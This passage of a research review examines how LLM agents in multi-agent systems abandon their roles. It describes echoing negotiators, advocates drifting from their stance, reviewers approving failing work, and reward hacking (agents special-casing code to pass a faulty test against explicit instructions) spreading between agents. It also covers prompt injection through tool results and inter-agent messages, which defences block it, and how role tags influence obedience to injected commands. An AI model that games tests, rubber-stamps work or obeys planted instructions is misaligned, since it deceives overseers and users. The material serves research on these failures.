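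A reviewer that repairs faulty code has overstepped, but it isn't echoing, because it hasn't adopted the programmer's view that the code was fine. Honest persuasion isn't echoing either. If the hotel's agent convinces the guest's agent that breakfast is worth another $10, the guest's agent has changed its view but is still buying for the guest. Personas in a long conversation can also drift towards similar content, but an echoing agent adopts one particular partner's position. The designers of CAMEL and ChatDev tried to prevent much the same failure under an earlier name, "role flipping".

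### Buyers' agents that speak for the seller

Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 customer agents with three seller agents, for 66 configurations. The agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had its own goals, tools and scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

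GPT-4o read each completed conversation and decided whether an agent had echoed, and in which message. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations. Other judges found echoing more often. On the same sample, GPT-4o found it in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%, so the reported rates depend considerably on the judge.

Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models, and customer agents echoed more than seller agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, whatever the product. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations, and GPT-5 did not exceed 10% in any of the three settings. Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly, from an average of 37.7% for non-reasoning models to 32.8% for reasoning models. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference.

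Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the role prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer. But these conversations lasted only about nine turns, so echoing usually began near the end, when the seller also confirms the terms, thanks the customer and offers further help. The model playing the customer may just be continuing in that style. Comparing quick deals with slow ones would separate the effect of length from the effect of closing a sale.

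About 93% of all runs ended in a completed transaction, so a designer who counted only bookings and sales would miss the echoing. The researchers checked only completed conversations for echoing, so the figure cannot show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail. They also did not compare the terms of deals with and without echoing. In one example, echoing helped the buyer. A dealer's agent asked $36,000 for a car with a backup camera. The buyer's agent, talking like a salesperson, "offered" the same package for $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted.

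Stronger role prompts reduced echoing only modestly. The strictest version told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed above 60%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models rather than the prompts, but their hotel prompts leave room for doubt. All three versions told the customer's agent that it had "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which only a hotel has. The simplest version also called it a "customer agent", which could be read as a customer service role. A prompt without these lines might have worked better.

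A fixed message format reduced echoing more. The program required every reply to have one field for the agent's role and another for its message, and passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9%, but this figure is not comparable with the overall averages because the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It left out the Gemini models, including the model that echoed most.

The researchers also tried repeating the role every few turns by adding it to the agent's own previous message. This backfired because agents began copying the reminder into their replies while still talking like hotel staff. Reminders can work better as separate messages. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations. Repeating the whole persona in a temporary message reduced drift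 by 35% to 38%, while an instruction to correct the specific behaviour that had changed reduced it by 87%. The study measured drift in how strongly the models displayed the assigned symptoms, so its results may not apply to echoing.

### Advocates that give way to evidence

An agent can also end up taking an opponent's position without imitating the opponent. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied TRUST, a system in which three agents rate political statements. A critical advocate looks for weaknesses, a balanced one takes no side, and a charitable one looks for the best reading. A program combines their scores into a grade and starts a second round if the scores differ too much.

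Dietrich had Mistral Large classify each advocate's stance by whether its reasoning tried to legitimise the statement, delegitimise it or do neither. The prompt told the classifier not to rely on specific vocabulary, since an agent can use generous words while dismissing a claim. Across 30 English statements with five runs each, the critical advocate kept its stance in 80% of texts and the balanced one in 89%. The charitable advocate, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 10%. The study has no human labels to check the classifier against, so some of these departures may be classification errors.

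The classifier labelled 69 of the charitable advocate's 150 texts critical, 66 balanced and 15 charitable. The table shows four measures of the drift calculated from these counts, with critical scored as −1, balanced as 0 and charitable as +1.

| Measure | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected drift distance | Average distance from the assigned stance, from 0 to 2 | 1.36 |
| Directional drift index | The same average with its direction | −1.36 |
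| Role drift index | Severity among the texts that left the role: 0.5 if all became balanced, 1 if all became critical | 0.76 |
| Entropy-based role stability | Spread of the labels: 0 if all are the same, 1.10 if evenly split | 0.95 |

The first two measures are always equal in size for the charitable advocate, because it can drift in only one direction. The last measure can mislead on its own, because a charitable advocate that turns critical every time scores 0, which is the score for perfect stability.

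The charitable advocate's original prompt partly caused the result, because it gave fact-checks precedence. Dietrich therefore wrote a second prompt, which asked for the valid core of a statement even when the facts contradicted it. Claude then kept the charitable stance in 39% of texts. The next table sorts Claude's texts, and those of a critical advocate running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, by the factual-quality score each advocate gave the statement.

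| Factual score | Charitable advocate kept its stance | Critical advocate kept its stance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | No texts | 100% of 22 |
| −1 | 0% of 71 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 | 100% of 4 | 0% of 22 |

Dietrich identifies two failure modes. In the "epistemic floor effect", a model cannot maintain the charitable role because a fact-check contradicts the statement. In "role-prior conflict", what the model learned in training overrides an instruction to criticise a well-supported statement. For example, Gemini was told to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants, but defended it in two of five runs.

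The table is weaker evidence for these mechanisms than it looks. The advocates assigned the factual scores themselves, so an agent that judged a statement false, for whatever reason, would both score it low and write a critical text. Both advocates also read a fact-check in every run, so its influence is hard to separate from that of training.

Changing the source of the fact-checks gives better evidence. On German statements, Perplexity's search model found an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement, and Gemini found 1.3. With Perplexity's reports, Claude kept the charitable stance in 33% of texts instead of 48%. Mistral Large barely changed, at 69% and 68%. Mistral also kept the role more often than Claude in English. When Mistral dropped the role, it tended to become neutral, whereas Claude more often turned critical. But Mistral classified its own texts, which may have favoured it.

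Whether a charitable advocate that yields to evidence has failed at its role depends on its prompt. Under the original prompt, it did what it was told. Abandoning a role would be the honest choice if the role required an agent to present a false claim as true, but the second prompt did not require that. Under that prompt, the advocate had to acknowledge contradictions in its factual score and still explain the legitimate concern behind the statement. An advocate that only lists the errors is honest but has not done this job. For example, one test statement holds that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral over their whole life. An advocate can call that false and still explain why someone might want to replace petrol cars.

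Yielding to evidence is also a weaker justification for switching sides on questions that evidence does little to settle. On ideologically charged English statements, such as those about restricting asylum, Claude kept the charitable stance in only 18% of texts, compared with about half on the other topics. When the charitable advocate joins the critics, the system loses a view it was built to include. Readers may also mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, and the program is less likely to start a second round.

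### National personas in debate

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had already seen agents change sides. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, they put GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss questions such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. These answers show which agents changed their opinion and which conformed, meaning that they voiced another view in the group and then returned to their own.

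In debates, 46% of agents that started as the only dissenter gave a different private answer afterwards, and 88% of those new answers matched the group's. Some of this was instability, since 15% of agents changed their answer even in groups that had agreed from the start. Having an ally made little difference, since 44% of agents in a minority of two also changed their answer. By contrast, in psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on people, a single ally greatly reduced conformity.

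Some agents lost their persona altogether, as when a Spanish agent began to speak "as the French agent". This happened about once in 200 messages when agents were told to collaborate, and much less often when they were told to debate. The paper's abstract says that debate made agents less consistent, but these results suggest the opposite.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a later study of other models, found that conformity also depends on how long agents interact and how large the majority is. Giving agents more developed personas and prompting them to reflect showed promise in reducing conformity.

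### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents copy each other's behavior as well as each other's opinions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Every prompt included instructions not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent model.

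When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. All the agents had the same job, so this was neither overstepping nor echoing in the strict sense, but agents did break a prohibition in their own prompts after seeing others break it.

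Agents could copy a teammate's cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record had no labels and the prompt did not explain how acceptance worked, 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, so most did not need permission. Acceptance increased copying further. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

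All 84 agents repeated the accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 repeated it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying therefore does not depend on deference to another agent.

Nor is the copying inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

### Why agents follow one another

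Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models echo because they are trained as helpful assistants. That training gives them far more practice serving customers than acting as customers, which would explain why customer agents echo more than seller agents.

Their transcripts suggest a more specific version of this explanation, in which the model mistakes its partner for its user. One guest's agent told the hotel's agent that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else, as an assistant might well say to the client it was booking for. Another agent's written reasoning apparently referred to the hotel's agent as "the user". In some of the cases the judge counted as speaking for the hotel, the guest's agent may therefore have mistaken the hotel's agent for its user.

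*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related view, that without a human partner a model's character settles into whatever training reinforced most. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), however, models stay close to the assistant character when discussing code or writing but move away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

In a fourth setting that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested, a medical consultation, most models never echoed. Assistant training also doesn't explain this result well, because a patient is as unlike an assistant as a hotel guest is. Pairing two customer agents would help test the explanation. If assistant training causes echoing, one of them should start offering its services even with no seller to imitate.

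Baltaji and colleagues favour the explanation that a model reads the other speakers' messages in the same context as its own role prompt, so their views also influence what it writes next. If so, marking more clearly who wrote what should help. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) showed each agent the conversation with its own messages labelled as its own and the rest as its partner's. In conversations of at most 20 messages, this reduced persona drift in three models compared with an ordinary labelled transcript and, according to human checks, eliminated echoing. Clear labels probably don't always prevent echoing, because the hotel and car agents still echoed even though their own messages already carried the model's message role.

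The cheating experiments offer stronger evidence that context matters. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so most of the increase in cheating must have come from the conversation.

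Role theory, from social psychology, emphasizes the situation. It holds that people follow the expectations attached to a position, so the same person acts differently as a parent and as an employee. By analogy, an agent could pick up a role from the conversation that competes with the one in its prompt, and its partner's replies could confirm the change. When the car buyer's agent began to talk like a salesperson, the dealer's agent accepted the offer and started the paperwork. The low rate of echoing among agents playing patients also fits role theory, because a doctor's authority makes the two positions hard to confuse.

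A model learns about its situation only through its context, so this account is a version of the shared-context explanation. It adds the prediction that a partner's reaction matters. An experiment in which the seller's agent corrects the buyer's first slip would test this directly. The closest evidence comes from Vaid, who had an honest teammate post a warning about the faulty test. When the record had no labels, the warning cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. When labels in the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A correction may therefore need to come before the rest of the system accepts the change.

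## Critics that approve too easily

Teams usually rely on a reviewer to correct the other agents. A reviewer that approves whatever it receives fails at this, even if it stays within its role and doesn't echo anyone. Researchers measure this rubber-stamping by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with those of an independent grader. The false acceptance rate is the share of failing work that the reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of passing work that it rejects.

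A reviewer can agree with the grader most of the time and still add nothing. If an executor submits 100 pieces of work and 90 are correct, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with the grader 90 times, but it also approves all 10 bad pieces, a false acceptance rate of 100%. Another reviewer catches 5 of the 10 bad pieces and wrongly rejects 9 of the good ones. It agrees with the grader only 86 times, but 94% of the work it approves is correct, compared with 90% for the first reviewer.

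An approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by

(1 − false rejection rate) / false acceptance rate

This ratio is 1 for the reviewer that approves everything, so its approval carries no information. The ratio for the other reviewer is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

### Verdicts in TeamBench

Kim and colleagues assigned three compact models to TeamBench's three roles in all 27 possible combinations. Each team attempted 25 tasks three times, for 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of these, the reviewer recorded a verdict that the researchers could compare with the grader's.

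| Reviewer's model | Verdicts | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected | Agreement with grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60.1% | 0.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77.0% | 18.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36.3% | 3.3% | 70.9% |
| All three | 1,083 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 62.7% |

The grader failed 72% of these submissions, so a reviewer that always wrote "fail" would have agreed with the grader more often than these reviewers did. Gemini approved bad work almost as often as good work. The grader passed 43% of all the submissions Gemini judged and 45% of the ones it approved. Rejections were much more informative, since the grader also failed 95% of the submissions that any of the three models rejected.

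The 49.4% rate excludes the 942 runs without a usable verdict, some of which ended in a timeout or a software error. Counting all of these as failing work that nobody approved lowers the rate to 22.3%. That figure is closer to how often bad work gets through the whole system, but it is a weaker measure of the reviewers' judgement, because a reviewer that runs out of time has not judged anything. The pooled 49.4% also gives more weight to the best reviewer, because GPT-5.4 Mini gave far more verdicts than Gemini, although each model was the reviewer in 675 runs. Weighting the three models' rates equally gives an average of 58%.

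Some of the apparent errors may be the grader's. The false acceptance rate was 38.7% on tasks that passed an audit, which included checking that the grader accepts a known correct solution.

A reviewer that approved everything would leave the team's score unchanged. The Gemini-3 Flash teams scored higher without a reviewer, so the harm must have come from the reviewer's interventions. Bad feedback to the executor is a more likely cause than the reviewer's edits, which Kim and colleagues blame, because the permissions in these teams blocked those edits.

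The effect also depends on the model. On the 90 leaderboard tasks, GPT-5.4 teams passed 34.4% without a reviewer and 27.8% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams passed 6.7% without one and 27.8% with one. A single Sonnet agent without the specification did as well as the full team, so the Sonnet teams without a reviewer probably scored low for some reason other than the missing review.

### How failing work gets approved

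Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false acceptances and found three recurring patterns. Some reviewers, most often Haiku, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini, repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without checking the work against the requirements. Still others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. A log of opened files would reveal which reviewers never looked at the evidence, but it might not reveal which ones just repeated the executor's claim, because they may have opened every file.

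Human reviewers also approved too easily. In a small study on the same platform, 18 people completed 40 sessions. In 11 of those sessions, three people worked as planner, executor and reviewer, with the same permissions as the agents. The reviewer approved the work all 11 times, although it met only 60% of the grader's checks on average and never met all of them. The true number of passes could be higher, because the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests when grading the work afterwards.

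In another 17 sessions, one person reviewed the work of two agents. The person approved the work in 16 sessions, but it passed the grader in only four. These sessions took a median of three minutes and two actions, compared with 26 minutes and 39 actions for the all-human teams.

After the all-human sessions, only 4 of 32 survey responses named missed verification as a main cause of failure, while 17 named time pressure and 14 named information missing across roles. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents' high rate of false acceptance and suggest that the reviewer's role is valuable but current models perform it badly. The survey is weak support for that contrast, since a reviewer who has overlooked a fault has no reason to report missed verification. The reviewers' verdicts suggest that people in this role have much the same weakness under time pressure.

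### Judging someone else's text

A separate reviewer could help simply because it reads the work as someone else's. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on single agents in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They had a model work on a problem, inserted a false step into its own reasoning (for example, 5 × 16 = 96), and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct the step.

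The researchers then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In one version, the false claim appeared only in that reasoning. In the others, the researchers also repeated it word for word in a user's message, as the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message that marked it as a stored memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows the percentage of replies that did so for 6 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each.

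| Model and subject | Own reasoning only | User's message | Tool output | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate. The two exceptions involved models that already flagged most of the errors.

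Repetition alone does not explain the increase. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose only from 17% to 23%. The message role may not fully explain it either. Putting the repeated claim in plain brackets raised the rate to 33%, while the rate was only 30% with a system message that had a meaningless tag in place of "memory", so the word "memory" accounted for much of the effect in that test.

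Flagging more errors did not produce more correct answers. Without an outside label, Qwen still reached the right final answer in 77% of the audits and Llama in 70%, usually by recalculating it without mentioning the false step. Outside labels changed these figures by between −13 and +17 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The benefit is therefore doubtful for an agent that has to solve the problem, but the label could matter a great deal for a reviewer, whose job is to point out errors.

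The same model responded very differently to the same words when only their label changed, which complicates the objection that a team of copies is just one model relabelled. But a single agent was enough to produce this effect, so a program could get it by showing an agent its own work as if it came from outside. The label also can't explain most false acceptance in TeamBench, where reviewers already received the work as another agent's and still approved half of the failing submissions. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the models in the labelling experiment are mostly old and the researchers chose problems on which the models had failed to correct themselves.

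### Lenient in one setting, strict in another

A model's leniency can vary. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) had models review a clean and a buggy version of each of 100 short Python programs. The reviewers included Claude Haiku 4.5, which never rejected passing work in TeamBench.

| | Haiku 4.5 in TeamBench | Haiku 4.5 on short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Specification, project files, executor's logs and messages | A short program |
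| Instructions | Pass only if every requirement holds | A prompt chosen in trials to limit Haiku's false alarms |
| Powers | Certify the work or send feedback | None beyond giving a verdict |
| Bad work approved | 60% | 2% |
| Good work rejected | 0% | 51% |

Strict instructions do not explain this contrast, because TeamBench's reviewer had them too. The power to block work is not a convincing explanation either, because the reviewer that withheld approval in the mathematics teams stayed about as reluctant to approve when its verdict no longer blocked anything.

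Differences in what reviewers can see fit the results better. A reviewer can see all of a short program or mathematical solution, and a model told to look for flaws can nearly always find something to object to. In a large software project, the verdict often depends on whether the code runs. TeamBench's reviewers could not run it, so the executor's report was the easiest thing to rely on. A direct test would let the same reviewer run the code and keep everything else the same.

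Some of the strict verdicts were also right. A panel of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, deciding by majority vote, flagged 5% of the clean programs from one collection and 42% from another, but Kadaboina found that some programs in the second collection had real defects that its tests missed. The exact rates are uncertain because only one person checked these cases and the trials used to choose the prompt included some of the same problems.

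A reviewer's strictness is separate from its ability to tell good work from bad. A panel's strictness also depends on the rule for combining votes, even when its members stay the same. Each cell in the table below gives the share of buggy programs the panel caught, followed by the share of clean programs it flagged.

| Panel | All three must object | Two must object | One must object |
|---|---|---|---|
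| Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 88% / 10% | 98% / 27% | 99% / 54% |
| Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B | 83% / 25% | 98% / 47% | 100% / 79% |

The panel with models from three developers raised more false alarms under every rule. It also contained weaker models, so this does not show that mixing developers is harmful.

Some models judge the same material more strictly than others. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 research papers. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers as at least a weak accept, while the two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, did so for 7% to 17%. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepted 27.4% of its 2026 submissions.

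A reviewer with a badly set threshold can still be useful. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), an AI panel gave a negative recommendation on 19 of 20 computer architecture papers. But it scored the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones on average (−0.23 against −0.43), so an author could still use it to compare drafts.

### Errors that reviewers share

Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models by a different Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

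The pattern extends beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose k reviewers each rate a piece of work, their errors are equally large, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average rating is then as accurate as that of

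k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of reviewers could be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Shared errors are also hard to detect by comparing models with one another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether judges favour reviews written by their own model family. It notes that this test cannot reveal a preference all the judges share, such as one for a certain prose style.

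Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) summarises Yuxiang Wei and colleagues' December 2026 study of AI review panels. The researchers had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Even together, the eight reviews did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings.

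The researchers also asked nine AI systems to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had presumably used them to make the original decisions. The main count of missed weaknesses also doesn't account for problems that only the AI panel noticed. The study therefore shows that AI panels differ from human reviewers and agree with one another, but not which group was right.

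King and Worthington (2026) rate AI reviews much more highly. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, they found AI reviews better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

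These findings can be consistent with those of Wei and colleagues. One AI review may be excellent, while seven more add little because they make similar points. The conference AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review.

### Correct criticism that changes nothing

A reviewer can find a real error without changing the result. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer with three peers who discussed a shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b and attempted 4,181 competition mathematics problems.

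| | Pipeline with reviewer | Discussion among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after reviewers' criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's executor usually kept its answer even when the criticism was right. In one case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. The executor also ignored most false warnings, which protected the pipeline from bad advice.

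A reviewer whose objections are accurate may still approve bad work. If it objects only to the most obvious faults, its objections will rarely be wrong, however much bad work it approves.

Some of the difference in uptake comes from the procedures. The peers all worked on one shared answer and had to approve it again, whereas the pipeline sent the criticism to the executor as separate advice. Yang and colleagues therefore tried two changes within the pipeline. One required the executor to acknowledge the criticism, but this reduced the share of useful criticism that led to a changed answer to 17.5% and the share of problems solved to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the rule by acknowledging the point without changing its answer.

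With the criticism placed directly in the executor's working context, the pipeline solved 86.3% of problems, slightly more than in its original form. But only 22.7% of useful criticism then led to a changed answer, less than in the original, so better uptake can't explain the gain. In a smaller test with Gemma 3, the peers again acted on far more of the useful criticism (74% against 9%), yet the overall ranking of the methods changed. Ignored criticism is clearly a weakness of the pipeline, but these results do not show how many more problems it would solve if the executor acted on the criticism.

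### Verification failures in proof search

The program that collects the verdicts can also make a panel fail. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. Each proof needed approval from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three long runs, 12 attempts reached this panel, and it approved none.

In 10 of the 12 cases, a technical failure made approval impossible, so those cases aren't evidence of strictness. Claude's review had either returned an error or arrived in a form that the program could not read, and the program recorded this as a rejection. Approval had to be unanimous, so one such failure was enough to block a proof. The researchers received no alert during the runs, and they suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and reporting it immediately.

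Gemini, meanwhile, was too lenient. It approved three claimed solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected, and called one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert checked these three attempts. Gemini had also written 10 of the 12 attempts, so the approvals could reflect general leniency or a preference for its own work.

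Rejections caused a further problem because the system saved useful statements from both proofs and reviews in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was that a certain equation gives p = 3/7. The reviewer had derived this to show that a proof was wrong, but the library kept it without that context. About 12% of the library's answers to later agents cited at least one such statement. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this misled any agent.

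### What improves a review

Song tested two common remedies, a fresh context and a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. Reviewing them in a new session barely helped. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance.

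Adding a different model helped more. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

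The comparison with Claude also depends on imperfect records. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and could not check the other Claude records against raw output. Even without firmer evidence, OpenAI released a tool in 2026 that adds review by a different model to coding assistants, according to the paper.

Tests provide information that another opinion cannot. MetaGPT added them because review by role had missed errors. But tests cover only what their author thought of, as the defects in the supposedly clean Python programs show, so a reviewer can still find errors that tests miss.

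Kim and colleagues suggest that reviewers should have to give evidence for each approval, but did not test this. The failed acknowledgement rule in the mathematics pipeline is a reason for caution, because an agent can produce the required words without doing the work. A rule that a program can check would be harder to satisfy that way. For example, the program could reject an approval unless the reviewer linked each requirement to a passing test result in the executor's logs.

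## Roles under hostile or misleading input

The reviewers in the previous experiments mostly judged honest work, but agents also read text written to mislead them, such as a web page with instructions for any agent that opens it, or a false message from a teammate. The model receives its role, the user's request, documents, tool results and teammates' messages as one sequence of tokens. Any part of that sequence can influence what it writes next, so misleading text can weaken the role's effect.

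### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to protect the designer's and user's instructions by training models to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that a model should resolve conflicts by following the instruction from the more privileged source. The system message usually ranks first and the user's message second, while the model may use information from a tool result but should never follow instructions in it. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five levels.

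Ordinary training data strengthens the ranking, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), because models in recorded conversations almost always obey the system message. As a result, a program that mistakenly puts untrusted text under a privileged tag gives that text more influence over the model.

The usual message roles don't include one for a teammate, so a program has to deliver the planner's message to the executor under another role, such as user or tool. If the message arrives as a user's, the executor should obey it, even if the planner has been misled. If it arrives as a tool result, the executor should treat it only as information, even though the executor's job is to follow the plan.

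### How models tell who is speaking

The ranking only works if the model recognises where each passage came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this by placing the same passages of web text under five tags (system, user, reasoning, final answer and tool result) and training a simple classifier to identify the tag from models' activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only what they changed in the activations.

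They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. On average, it rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's. The style of the text was enough for the classifier to identify it as reasoning, whatever the tag.

In four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, users' messages from 200 conversations still had an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's when placed under a tool tag, and at most 20% of being a tool result. Text also looked less like a system message the further it was from the start of the context, and inserting system tags did not change this. The end of a long role prompt may therefore carry less authority than the beginning.

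In the self-correction experiments, both the tag on a false claim and the wording of its label affected how often models flagged it. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that tags and wording contribute to the same internal signal, and that wording dominates when they conflict.

A model that mistakes a command's source may still refuse it. In one test, all but one of the models ignored at least 98% of ordinary planted commands. The researchers attribute this to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. But in a separate test of 1,000 attempts to plant a command in a web page, agents obeyed 2% of the commands that looked least like a user's by this measure and 70% of those that looked most like a user's. The researchers did not measure the activations of any leading commercial model, so it is unclear whether the strongest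 models identify sources better.

### Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often planted instructions make agents in a team leave their roles. The team analysed financial documents and had six agents: an orchestrator, a retrieval agent, a coding agent, an analyst, a compliance agent and an agent that wrote the output. System prompts told the agents to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

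Instructions in tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts, and those in messages between agents succeeded in 31%. The table shows how these rates changed with three of the defences and with all four together.

| Defence | Through tool results | Through agents' messages |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 43% | 2.8% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 9.5% | 31% |
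| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% |
| All four defences | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use another role's tools, but most of the other attacks still worked. A misled compliance agent can approve a bad request using only its own powers.

Two of the results are hard to explain. Signing messages stopped nearly all of these attacks, even though a signature only proves which agent sent a message, and an agent that has already accepted a planted instruction would normally sign its next message too. Checking the text that enters and leaves each agent should have caught some of the instructions in agents' messages, yet the rate for those instructions stayed at 31%.

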